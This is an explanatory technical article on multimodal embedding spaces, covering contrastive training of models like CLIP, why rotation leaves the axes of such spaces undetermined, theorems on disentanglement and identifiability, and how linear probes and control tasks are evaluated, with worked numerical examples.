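# Multimodal embedding spaces: interpretable dimensions, comparison across models, and grounding

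## What is a multimodal embedding space?

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a trained model assigns to an input such as a photograph, a sentence or a few seconds of sound. A model's embedding space is the set of all the vectors it assigns, together with the distances and angles between them. The space is multimodal if it contains vectors for more than one kind of input, or modality. For example, a photo of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" each have a vector, and training has brought these two vectors closer to each other than to most others. Such spaces are useful for search, recommendation and classification because inputs with similar content tend to have nearby vectors. To find pictures for a typed query, a program turns the query into a vector and returns the images whose vectors are nearest.

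Multimodal embedding models perform very well on tasks that cross from one modality to another, but researchers still poorly understand how the vectors encode meaning (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026, *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*).

### From input to vector

The encoder, the part of a model that produces the vector, is a neural network built as a stack of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes the result to the next layer. For an image, the first numbers come from the pixels, which many current encoders divide into small square patches. For text, they come from tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own starting vector in a lookup table. A final step turns the output of the top layer into one list of fixed length. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes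 a typical version of this step in an open Google model. The model averages the top layer's vectors over all the tokens, applies one linear map, and scales the result to length one. The output is 768 numbers, whether the input was a single word or a video clip.

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity. Multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths:

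cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite ways. Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers per input:

- dog photo: (2, 1, 2)
- dog caption: (1, 2, 2)
- car photo: (2, −2, 1)

Each vector has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9. For the dog photo and its caption, the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the cosine is 8/9, about 0.89. The cosine is 4/9, about 0.44, for the dog photo and the car photo, and 0 for the caption and the car photo. Doubling every number in one vector would not change these cosines, because cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions.

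### Encoders trained apart

The arithmetic works on any two lists of equal length, but the result is meaningful only if both vectors come from the same space. For example, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta, on 142 million images and no text, so its training did not align its vectors with those of any text encoder. Two versions of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image, and training adjusts the student until its output matches the teacher's. The researchers left text out because a caption only approximates what an image contains, so an encoder that learns from captions may lose fine visual detail.

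A text-only language model, by contrast, learns by predicting the next token and receives no images. If DINOv2 encodes a dog photo and the language model encodes a sentence about dogs, the seventh number in one vector has nothing to do with the seventh number in the other, so a cosine between the two vectors would be meaningless. Researchers can still use other measures to compare the layout of the two spaces, for instance whether dogs lie closer to wolves than to cars in both.

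### Encoders trained into a joint space

In a joint space, encoders for two or more modalities are trained together so that their vectors can be compared directly. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced the best-known example, OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. A linear map after each encoder gives both outputs the same number of coordinates, and the model then scales every vector to length one. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

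Radford and colleagues first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow because people write very different things next to similar pictures. They switched to the easier task of picking out which caption belongs to which image, and measured a fourfold gain in efficiency over a simple word-predicting baseline. *DINOv3* (2025) still lists two encoders trained in CLIP's way, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, among the strongest public image encoders.

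Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues (2022) did the same for sound and text in *CLAP*. They started from an audio encoder that outputs 2,048 numbers and a text encoder that outputs 768, and trained two linear maps that convert both outputs to 1,024 numbers. To classify a recording, the system embeds a sentence such as "this is a sound of a dog barking" for each candidate label and picks the label whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the recording. This method was 82.6% accurate on ESC50, a collection of everyday sounds where chance accuracy is 2%, with no training on that collection's labels.

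One of their side experiments deserves more attention than it usually gets. With both encoders frozen, so that training could change little more than the linear maps, accuracy on ESC50 was still about 56%. Two networks with separate histories could therefore be brought a good part of the way together by very simple means. (The audio encoder had already trained on two million clips from a large collection of sound events, so it did not start from nothing.)

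CLIP and CLAP are limited because their encoders work separately. *Text-Prompted CLAP* (2026) notes that a recording therefore gets the same vector whatever text a user compares it with. Neither system can embed a photo and a question about it as one input.

### The contrastive loss

A loss is a number that training pushes down. CLIP and CLAP both use a contrastive loss, which works on a batch of N matched pairs at a time. Write s(i, j) for the cosine between photo i and caption j. The probability that photo i "picks" its own caption is

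p(i) = exp(s(i, i)/τ) / [exp(s(i, 1)/τ) + … + exp(s(i, N)/τ)]

and its loss is −log p(i). The same calculation runs the other way, with each caption choosing among the photos, and the total loss averages the two. The symbol τ stands for the temperature, a small positive number that magnifies differences between cosines. In CLIP it starts at 0.07 and training then adjusts it.

Take a batch of three pairs with these cosines:

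| | dog caption | car caption | beach caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| car photo | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| beach photo | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

For the dog photo, the right caption contributes exp(0.3/0.07), about 72.7, and each of the two wrong captions contributes exp(0.1/0.07), about 4.2. The right caption's probability is therefore 72.7 / (72.7 + 4.2 + 4.2), or about 0.90. The loss is about 0.11, compared with 1.10 if all three captions were equally likely.

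A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of roughly 73 degrees, so the photo and its caption are far apart even though the loss is already low. Adding 0.6 to every cosine in the table would raise the matched ones to 0.9 and the mismatched ones to 0.7, but the probability would still be 0.90, because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels. The training loss therefore depends on the gap between the cosines of right and wrong pairs, and hardly at all on their absolute level.

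The gap needed between matched and mismatched cosines depends on the batch size and the temperature. CLIP trained on batches of 32,768 pairs. At τ = 0.07, if an image's matching caption had a cosine of 0.3 and all the others had 0.1, the match would get a probability of only about 0.0005. Reaching a probability of 0.90 would take a gap of about 0.88. At τ = 0.01, the lowest value Radford and colleagues allowed, a gap of 0.13 is enough to reach it. So a raw cosine of 0.3 may not mean the same degree of likeness in two different models.

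Images and text can also occupy separate regions of a joint space, because nothing forces matched items to coincide. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) mention this "modality gap" in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. Designers can add terms to the loss to counter this sort of separation. In EmbeddingGemma 2's loss, Schechter Vera and colleagues also contrast queries with other queries and targets with other targets to stop the two groups from drifting into separate parts of the space.

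### Images and text in the same layers

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have a different design. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the common version. A vision encoder turns an image into a sequence of vectors, and a small network called the projector maps each one to the same number of dimensions as the language model's token vectors. The resulting image tokens join the text tokens in one sequence, which passes through the language model's layers. The model is trained to predict the words of captions, with no contrastive loss. Such a model has a vector for every image token at every layer, rather than one vector per image, so its embedding space is a series of spaces, one for each layer.

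Krojer and colleagues paired three vision encoders (CLIP, its close relative SigLIP, and DINOv2, which was trained without text) with three language models. For each of the nine combinations, they trained only the projector and left the encoder and language model frozen. An automatic judge gave captions from the DINOv2 combinations an average score of 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the CLIP and SigLIP combinations. An encoder trained without text can therefore be attached to a language model, but the captions are worse, probably because the encoder had no text in training.

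Researchers disagree about the layer at which text and image representations align. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) present evidence that alignment begins at layer 1 in Google's Gemma 3, contrary to what they describe as the established view that it occurs only in late layers. They worked backwards from the representation of a word to an image that would produce it. At layer 1, more than half of the resulting images showed recognisable features of the animal, activity or season that the word named.

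A model can also process image patches and text tokens in one network from the start of training, without a separate image encoder. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) call this design early fusion and the design with a separate image encoder late fusion. Across 457 trained models, they found that the two perform about equally well when all parts are trained from scratch, though early fusion does slightly better at small computing budgets.

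By 2026, some systems combined a joint space with shared layers. In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) started with Google's multimodal language model Gemini, averaged its token vectors into one embedding of 3,072 numbers, and trained the model with a contrastive loss. EmbeddingGemma 2 uses the same design with 744 million parameters. Both models can embed a photo together with a question. Much of the research on what joint spaces contain has examined CLIP and its relatives, which use two separate encoders, so the results may not apply to these newer designs.

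### Coordinates, directions and dimensions

A coordinate is one of the raw numbers in a vector. In the toy example, the first coordinate is 2 for the dog photo, 1 for the dog caption and 2 for the car photo, so it can't be used to tell dogs from cars.

A direction is any straight line through the space, usually a weighted mix of coordinates. A vector's score along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 0.6 times its first coordinate plus 0.8 times its second. The dog photo scores 2.0, the dog caption 2.2 and the car photo −0.4. This direction separates the dogs from the car, though neither of the coordinates it mixes is labeled "dog".

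A dimension is a property that varies between items and that a person can name, such as brightness or size. Three items are too few to tell whether the direction above corresponds to dogs, animals in general, or pictures taken on grass. Engineers also call each coordinate of an embedding a dimension. A "768-dimensional" embedding is a list of 768 numbers, which need not correspond to properties that people can name.

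Individual coordinates often make no sense to a human reader. Inside a network, the coordinates are the values of units called neurons, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes many neurons that respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. One possible reason is that the meaningful directions do not line up with the coordinates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can happen even when those directions are at right angles to each other, for example after the space is rotated. Another possible reason is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has coordinates. The directions then have to overlap, so reading along one also picks up a little of the others.

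Not every dimension has a direction of its own. The idea that each one does goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. They also cite work showing that the days of the week lie on a circle in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that directions capture some properties approximately, but that they almost certainly do not capture every property in current types of language model.

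### Three questions about such spaces

At present, whether people can describe an embedding space along independent dimensions that they can name depends a good deal on the method they use. When Krojer and colleagues matched image tokens to words in the context of whole sentences, they could interpret 68% of the tokens on average across 15 models, compared with 32% and 24% for two older methods. Monitoring and steering require a direction that affects what the model does, as well as a readable label. For example, the survey by Lee and colleagues cites Templeton and colleagues, who found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. Strengthening that direction steered the model's answers towards the bridge.

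A separate question is whether spaces from different models, modalities or people can be compared. This matters in practice because it determines whether a finding about one model is useful for another. Lee and colleagues warn that a result from one model may not hold in another with different data or architecture. Similarity between models can also come from how they were trained. Part of EmbeddingGemma 2's training pulled its vectors towards those of Gemini Embedding 2, so similarity between those two spaces would not be evidence that models in general converge on the same space.

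Grounding is whatever connects a representation to the things or physical quantities it is about. The contrastive loss is computed only from cosines between vectors, not from physical quantities such as wavelength, distance or sound level. It links a photo to a caption, and both are representations. But a camera made the photo by recording real light, so the space does have some connection to the world. It is unclear whether that connection is enough for a direction that someone has labelled "brightness" to be about brightness.

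## Can training data alone determine a space's independent dimensions?

Training data cannot determine a space's independent dimensions without extra assumptions. Many embedding spaces usually fit the same data and training loss equally well, but they differ in which properties line up with which coordinates. A representation is called identifiable if the data and the training objective fix it uniquely, apart from stated changes such as rotation. It is called disentangled if each underlying factor of the data, such as an object's size or the brightness of a scene, has its own coordinate or direction.

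### Rotation and the contrastive loss

The contrastive loss used to train CLIP depends on the embeddings only through their cosines. An orthogonal matrix R rotates or mirrors a space without changing any length or angle, which in symbols means RᵀR = I. Multiplying every image vector a and every text vector b by the same R therefore leaves their products unchanged:

(Ra) · (Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = a · b

For example, the dog photo (2, 1, 2) and its caption (1, 2, 2) have a cosine of 8/9. Rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 2.12, 2) and (−0.71, 2.12, 2). The products add up to −0.5 + 4.5 + 4 = 8, so the cosine is still 8/9. But the first coordinate has changed from 2 to 0.71 for the photo and from 1 to −0.71 for the caption, so any meaning a person had assigned to it no longer holds. CLIP could produce the rotated vectors exactly, because each of its encoders ends in a linear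 map whose weights can be multiplied by R.

In *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning*, Zhao and Li (2026) prove that rotations and reflections are the only changes of this kind that leave every cosine the same. They also compared OpenAI's CLIP with two versions that were trained separately or built differently. They trained a linear probe (a simple classifier on frozen embeddings) to recognise concepts in one model and applied it to the other. The probe scored 0.28 on the other model's unchanged vectors and 0.92 after they fitted a single rotation between the two spaces. This suggests that the models arranged the same concepts in much the same way along different axes. It was not a direct test of the original coordinates, because they had first reduced each model's vectors to 32 principal directions.

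The optimiser, as well as the loss, can influence the axes. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales the update of each weight separately, so its results depend on the coordinates in which the weights are written. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* illustrates this by rotating a network's parameters, training it, and then undoing the rotation. Plain gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. In theory, the coordinates of the vector passed between a language model's layers should be no more meaningful than random directions, but in practice they are more meaningful. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally attributed this to Adam.

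The preference for particular axes seems to be small. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each coordinate of one language model to the most similar coordinate of another, then repeated the matching after a random rotation. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with the rotated ones. The gap was positive in all 12 pairs of models and grew during training, but the best rotation they could find aligned the models far better than the original axes did. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, claims that separately trained transformers differ by an essentially random rotation, and a gap of only 0.02 is hard to distinguish from that. Both studies used language models, and the preference may be stronger in image encoders. De Varda and colleagues cite work by Khosla and colleagues in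 which the axes of vision networks came much closer to the best possible match.

### Size and brightness: a worked example

Suppose that size s and brightness b vary independently across a set of images, and that both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Define two new quantities:

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

If size s and brightness b are independent standard normals, their scaled sum and difference are u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2. Both u and v have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The joint density of s and b is proportional to exp(−(s² + b²)/2). Because s² + b² = u² + v², the joint density of u and v has the same formula. So u and v are also independent standard normals, and no statistic of the data can show whether "size and brightness" or "sum and difference" is the right description. Collecting more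 images would not help. Similarly, a map of how similar colours look does not determine which axes to draw on it. People would choose size and brightness because they already have words for them.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to that, and so on. In this example every direction has variance 1, so PCA cannot single any out. If size had variance 4, PCA would find it first, but rescaling the measurements to equal variance would remove that difference. *Representation Biases* also warns that variance is not always a good proxy for importance.

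The result is different if the factors are uniform, with every value between −1 and 1 equally likely. The points (s, b) then fill a square, which becomes a diamond when plotted in terms of u and v. The new pair is still uncorrelated but no longer independent. When u reaches its maximum of about 1.41, s and b must both be 1, so v must be 0, but when u is 0, v can be anything from about −1.41 to 1.41.

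Independent component analysis (ICA) exploits this by searching for axes along which the coordinates are independent. One version uses excess kurtosis, a measure of a distribution's shape that is 0 for a normal distribution and −1.2 for a uniform one. For a coordinate at an angle θ to the size axis, excess kurtosis equals −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is −1.2 at 0 degrees and −0.6 at 45 degrees. Turning the axes until the value is as far from 0 as possible recovers size and brightness, but not their order or signs. If the factors are normally distributed, the value is 0 at every angle, so the search can't identify their axes.

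This explains a result in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026). Whitening transforms a space so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Any rotation of a whitened space is still whitened, so means and covariances can't determine the rotation, but finer structure, such as the corners of the square, sometimes can.

In a joint space, axes can also be chosen by how strongly images and captions vary together along them. Zhao and Li prove that ranking whitened directions by this strength fixes the axes, up to sign, if all the strengths differ. In OpenAI's CLIP, the first axis separated animals from flowers and fruit, and the second picked out vehicles. These axes are unique and fairly easy to interpret, but they need not be independent factors of the data. The estimated axes also become unreliable when two strengths are nearly equal.

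### The beta-VAE and the impossibility theorem

This form of ICA assumes that the factors combine linearly, but in photographs they do not. Moving an object across a picture, for example, does not add a fixed pattern to the pixels. In the late 2010s, researchers instead tried to learn disentangled coordinates from unlabelled images with neural networks. The best-known method was the beta-VAE.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that turns an image x into a mean μ and a spread σ for each coordinate. The network draws a random vector z from those normal distributions, and a decoder tries to reproduce the image from z. The beta-VAE minimises

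reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for the image, p(z) is a standard normal, and KL measures how far the first is from the second. A coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the coordinate contributes 0 and carries no information, while one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 contributes about 3.8. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE. A higher β penalizes information more heavily, and researchers hoped that the network would then use one coordinate for each factor. But rotating a standard normal doesn't change it, so p(z) can't select the axes. Any preference for particular axes has to come from elsewhere, such as the separate σ for each coordinate.

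Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can determine the independent dimensions of arbitrary data from the data alone. If there are two or more independent factors z with a joint density, infinitely many one-to-one functions f leave the distribution of the factors unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is therefore entangled with respect to f(z). Both sets of factors can produce exactly the same distribution of images, so a method that receives only images cannot determine which set is right.

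Once f can be nonlinear, the training data no longer determine the factors, even if the factors are uniform. Suppose we convert each factor's percentile to the matching value on a bell curve, take the sum and difference, divide both by √2, and convert the results back to percentiles. An image at the 90th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness has bell-curve values of 1.28 and 0, so both new coordinates are 0.91, or about the 82nd percentile. If only brightness rises, to the 90th percentile, both new coordinates change, one to about the 96.5th percentile and the other to the 50th. The new coordinates are also uniform and independent, so a test for independence can't distinguish them from the originals.

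The theorem holds even with infinite data, but it covers arbitrary data sets and does not account for structure that real ones may have (*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020)). A particular network might still tend towards the right solution. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six strengths of the disentangling term and 50 random seeds (starting points for training) on each of seven data sets of simple images, such as sprites and rendered cars. All models had the same network architecture and ten coordinates.

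Method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. The researchers also found no way to identify the good runs without labels. Settings that had scored best on one data set matched or beat a random choice 80.7% of the time on the same data set and score, but only 59.3% of the time on a different data set. Higher scores also did not reliably reduce the number of examples a classifier needed.

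I think the most telling result concerns correlation.

 

Most of the methods made the coordinates of the sampled vectors z uncorrelated, as intended. But in practice people use the vector of means μ as the embedding, and its coordinates generally became more correlated as the disentangling term grew stronger.

### What disentanglement scores measure

All six scores in the experiment compare coordinates with known factors, so they need labels or access to the program that generated the images.

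| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BetaVAE | How accurately a linear classifier identifies which factor stayed fixed across a set of images |
| FactorVAE | The same task, with a majority vote in place of the linear classifier |
| Mutual information gap | For each factor, how much more the best coordinate reveals about it than the second best |
| Modularity | Whether each coordinate depends on at most one factor |
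| DCI disentanglement | Whether each coordinate is important for predicting one factor rather than several |
| SAP | For each factor, the difference in prediction error between the two most predictive coordinates |

In the size and brightness example, u and v contain equal amounts of information about size, so the mutual information gap is 0. Yet (u + v)/√2 gives the size exactly. A low score can therefore mean that the information is missing or only that it lies along different axes.

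Researchers still use disentanglement scores to evaluate joint spaces. *LatentVerse* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating multimodal representations, includes a disentanglement test. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) cites 2024 work in which higher disentanglement scores, including DCI, correlated across CLIP models with better recognition of unfamiliar combinations of attributes and objects. A rotation can change a DCI score without changing any of CLIP's cosines, so it is hard to see how the score itself could explain the difference in recognition.

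### Assumptions that restore identifiability

Extra information about each item can rule out the unwanted rotations. Hyvärinen and colleagues (2019) and Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) proved results of this kind for auxiliary variables, such as a class label or a time stamp. Broadly, they assume that the factors are independent once the variable is known, that the factors' distributions change enough across its values, and that the data preserve all the information in the factors.

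Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of indoor and outdoor photos. Among the indoor photos, size has a variance of 4 and brightness has a variance of 1, and among the outdoor photos these are reversed. Over all the photos, both variances are 2.5, so PCA has no preferred axes. Among the indoor photos alone, the rotated axes u and v have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, while size and brightness remain uncorrelated. The labels therefore reveal the original axes even though the factors are normal within each group. Labels like these are easy to find, but it is much harder to check the assumption that they account for all dependence between the factors.

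Sparsity, the assumption that only a few factors are active or relevant at a time, can also fix the axes. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite embeddings as sums of a few learned directions, rely on it. A related constraint requires every coordinate to be zero or positive. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy this constraint, but rotating them by 45 degrees makes one coordinate negative. *CCAR* (2026) describes non-negative contrastive learning as an attempt to break the rotation symmetry in this way. Zhao and Li point out that the non-negativity constraint excludes some relationships, and in their synthetic test it raised the fitting error from 0.0004 to about 4.25.

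*Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (2026) applies sparsity to the links between modalities. Pairs of modalities determine groups of shared factors, but a single coordinate can still mix several factors within a group. Separating them requires a further assumption about which pairs share which factors. The assumption is plausible if, say, images and text share colour while text and sound share loudness, but it does little to separate two factors that always appear in the same modalities.

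### Paired images and text

The theorem closest to CLIP's training comes from Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*. They divide the factors behind an image and its caption into content, which is identical in both, style, which may change between them, and factors specific to one modality. The content factors may depend on each other, and may influence style. The theorem assumes that:

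- all factors are continuous, and their joint density is positive almost everywhere
- smooth, invertible functions turn the factors into images and text
- every style factor has some chance of changing between the two
- the encoders reach the minimum of an idealised contrastive loss, and their output has as many coordinates as there are content factors

The encoders then recover the content as a block. The learned vector is h(c), where c is the list of content factors and h is some invertible function. If size and brightness are the content, the embedding contains both and nothing else, but its two coordinates could be u and v or a more complicated mixture. The pairing separates shared from unshared information without separating the shared factors from one another.

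Daunhawer and colleagues tested this with rendered scenes and generated captions. Object shape and position were content, object colour was style, and the object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour appeared only in the images. The embeddings encoded shape and position well unless they had too few coordinates, and mostly discarded the factors specific to images. When they had more coordinates than they needed for shape and position, they also encoded object colour. According to the theorem, the embeddings should also have discarded the captions' phrasing, but a classifier could recover it with 48–80% accuracy. The researchers attribute this to phrasing being discrete, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

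Captions from the web depart further from these assumptions. Words are discrete, nobody knows the number of content factors, and one caption may mention a dog's colour while the next leaves it out. *SmartCLIP* (2025) addresses the last problem with masks that adapt the comparison to each caption, and gives conditions under which its method recovers the underlying factors. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) extends the theory from whole captions to words and phrases to explain why CLIP handles combinations of concepts poorly.

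Other recent theorems concern how tightly contrastive training constrains an embedding space. According to *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), separately trained models match up to a linear map, which is a rotation if the embeddings are varied enough. Zimmermann and colleagues had proved in 2021 that contrastive training can recover the true factors up to rotation. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that this can fail when the training pairs are not diverse enough, because a distorted space then achieves a lower loss than any rotation of the true factors. The proofs do not establish whether web-scale data are diverse enough, which is an empirical question.

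### Factors that depend on each other

Many of these results assume independent factors, but properties that people name are often related. For example, large objects tend to be heavy. An object's log weight is the sum of its log volume and log density. If log volume and log density are independent and have equal variance, log volume and log weight have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71. A perfect method for finding independent factors would return volume and density, and weight would be a mixture of the two, even though people can feel an object's weight directly and usually have to work out its density.

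Size and weight are nevertheless separate in another sense, because someone can change one without the other by filling a suitcase with books instead of clothes. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) bases a theorem on a related idea. The theorem requires that each factor can take any value in its range whatever the values of the others, but the factors don't have to be statistically independent. In a warehouse where boxes of every size weigh anything from 1 to 20 kilograms, size and weight meet this condition even if the big boxes are usually heavier. They don't meet it among solid blocks of wood, stone and metal, because a large enough block can't be as light as a small one. For those blocks, volume and density meet the condition if every size comes in every material. The choice of factors therefore depends on which objects are in the data.

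The theorem also requires that changing different factors moves the data in perpendicular directions. This is a strong condition for raw pixels. Enlarging a white ball on a dark background brightens the pixels around its edge, and turning up the light brightens them too, so the two changes are not perpendicular.

Data that record changes offer a more direct way to learn dimensions that can be manipulated separately. *Equivariance by Contrast* (2025) trains a model on groups of before-and-after pairs, where every pair in a group shows the same transformation. The model infers the transformation from some of the pairs, applies it to a new item, and picks the correct result from a set of alternatives. Such data are common in neuroscience and biology, and neighbouring moments in a recording can sometimes serve the same purpose. An ordinary captioned photo doesn't record a change, since it might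 show a suitcase full of books but not the same suitcase after someone has taken them out.

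## What does a successful probe show?

Even if training data doesn't fix a space's axes, researchers can choose a property in advance and look for a direction that tracks it. They usually do this with a linear probe, which can be a classifier or a regression. A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded from the vectors. It takes a further test to show that the model uses the property, and another to show that the property is a dimension separate from others. People often make these claims after a probe succeeds.

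### Fitting and testing a linear probe

To test whether an image encoder's vectors contain information about brightness, a researcher would:

1. freeze the model, so that its weights no longer change
2. run a set of images through it and store each image's vector x with a label y, such as "bright" or "dark"
3. fit weights w and an offset b so that w · x + b is positive for bright images and negative for dark ones
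4. apply the same w and b to images left out of the fitting, and count the correct answers

When a probe predicts a measured quantity, ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty, λ|w|², which discourages large weights. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. Rotating the space would rotate the fitted weights with it and leave every prediction unchanged, so a probe can succeed whatever the raw coordinates mean.

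A probe's accuracy on the images used to fit it can be meaningless. For example, *ProbeScout* (2026), an image-search tool, uses a frozen SigLIP encoder that outputs 768 numbers per image. Suppose we have 500 images, and no image's vector is a weighted sum of the others. Fitting the labels exactly means solving 500 equations, w · x = y, with 768 unknown weights. A solution exists for every possible set of labels, including labels assigned by coin flip.

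The same thing happens with two items and two coordinates. For the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1), the weights (−1, 1) give scores of 1 and −1, and the weights (1, −1) give −1 and 1. The weights (1/3, 1/3) give both items a score of 1.

On new images, the coin-flip probe would be right only about half the time, which is why step 4 matters. But held-out images are a poor test if they are near-copies of the images used for fitting. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) trained probes to tell altered images from the originals and always kept both versions of an image on the same side of the split between fitting and held-out images.

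### Control tasks

Repeated words cause a similar problem. Most words in a held-out sentence also occur in the training sentences, so a probe could memorise an answer for each word without using any grammatical information in the embedding. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task. In the real task, their probes labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using embeddings from ELMo, a 2018 language model. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared.

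| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network can learn nearly any labelling of words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% and 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 and 31.4).

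*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can learn the random labels. Its prompt-based probe scored 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. Random labels are assigned by word, and embeddings usually encode which word they represent, so a high control score may partly reflect the embedding.

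Later studies have adapted the control to the shortcut a probe might use. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the targets ten times and, for regressions, reported 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to the average shuffled error. An error of 200 km against a shuffled error of 800 km would score 0.75. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning help to recover an answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the study shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

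According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the property. I think this claim is too strong. If every dog in a set of photos is on grass, a "dog" probe that detects grass will have high accuracy and high selectivity. Only photos of dogs elsewhere, or of grass without dogs, would show that the probe is detecting grass.

### Lines and circles

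Probes can recover detailed information. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Llama 2 and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. For the 70-billion-parameter model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, but only 0.36 for places in New York City. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the world figure only to 0.93, so the linear probe had already recovered most of the information the network could find.

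A probe could succeed even if the model contained no map. If the model had a separate direction for each country, the probe could add these up, weighting each by the country's latitude, and the geography would come from the probe's training labels. Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where chance is 0.5. The probes placed the missing countries roughly correctly relative to other countries, but not in the right absolute position. This suggests that the model had learned some geography and the probe had learned to convert it to latitude and longitude.

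The linear representation hypothesis generalises from results like these. Its strong form is that every property a network uses has its own direction, and its weak form is that some properties do. Lee and colleagues argue that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of the properties it covers. They recommend testing one property at a time in a named model, layer and dataset. A probe's accuracy also depends on how the property is defined. In a model trained on games of Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

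Counterexamples to the strong form include the days of the week. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, and we score each one along the direction that points to Monday:

| Days | Score |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

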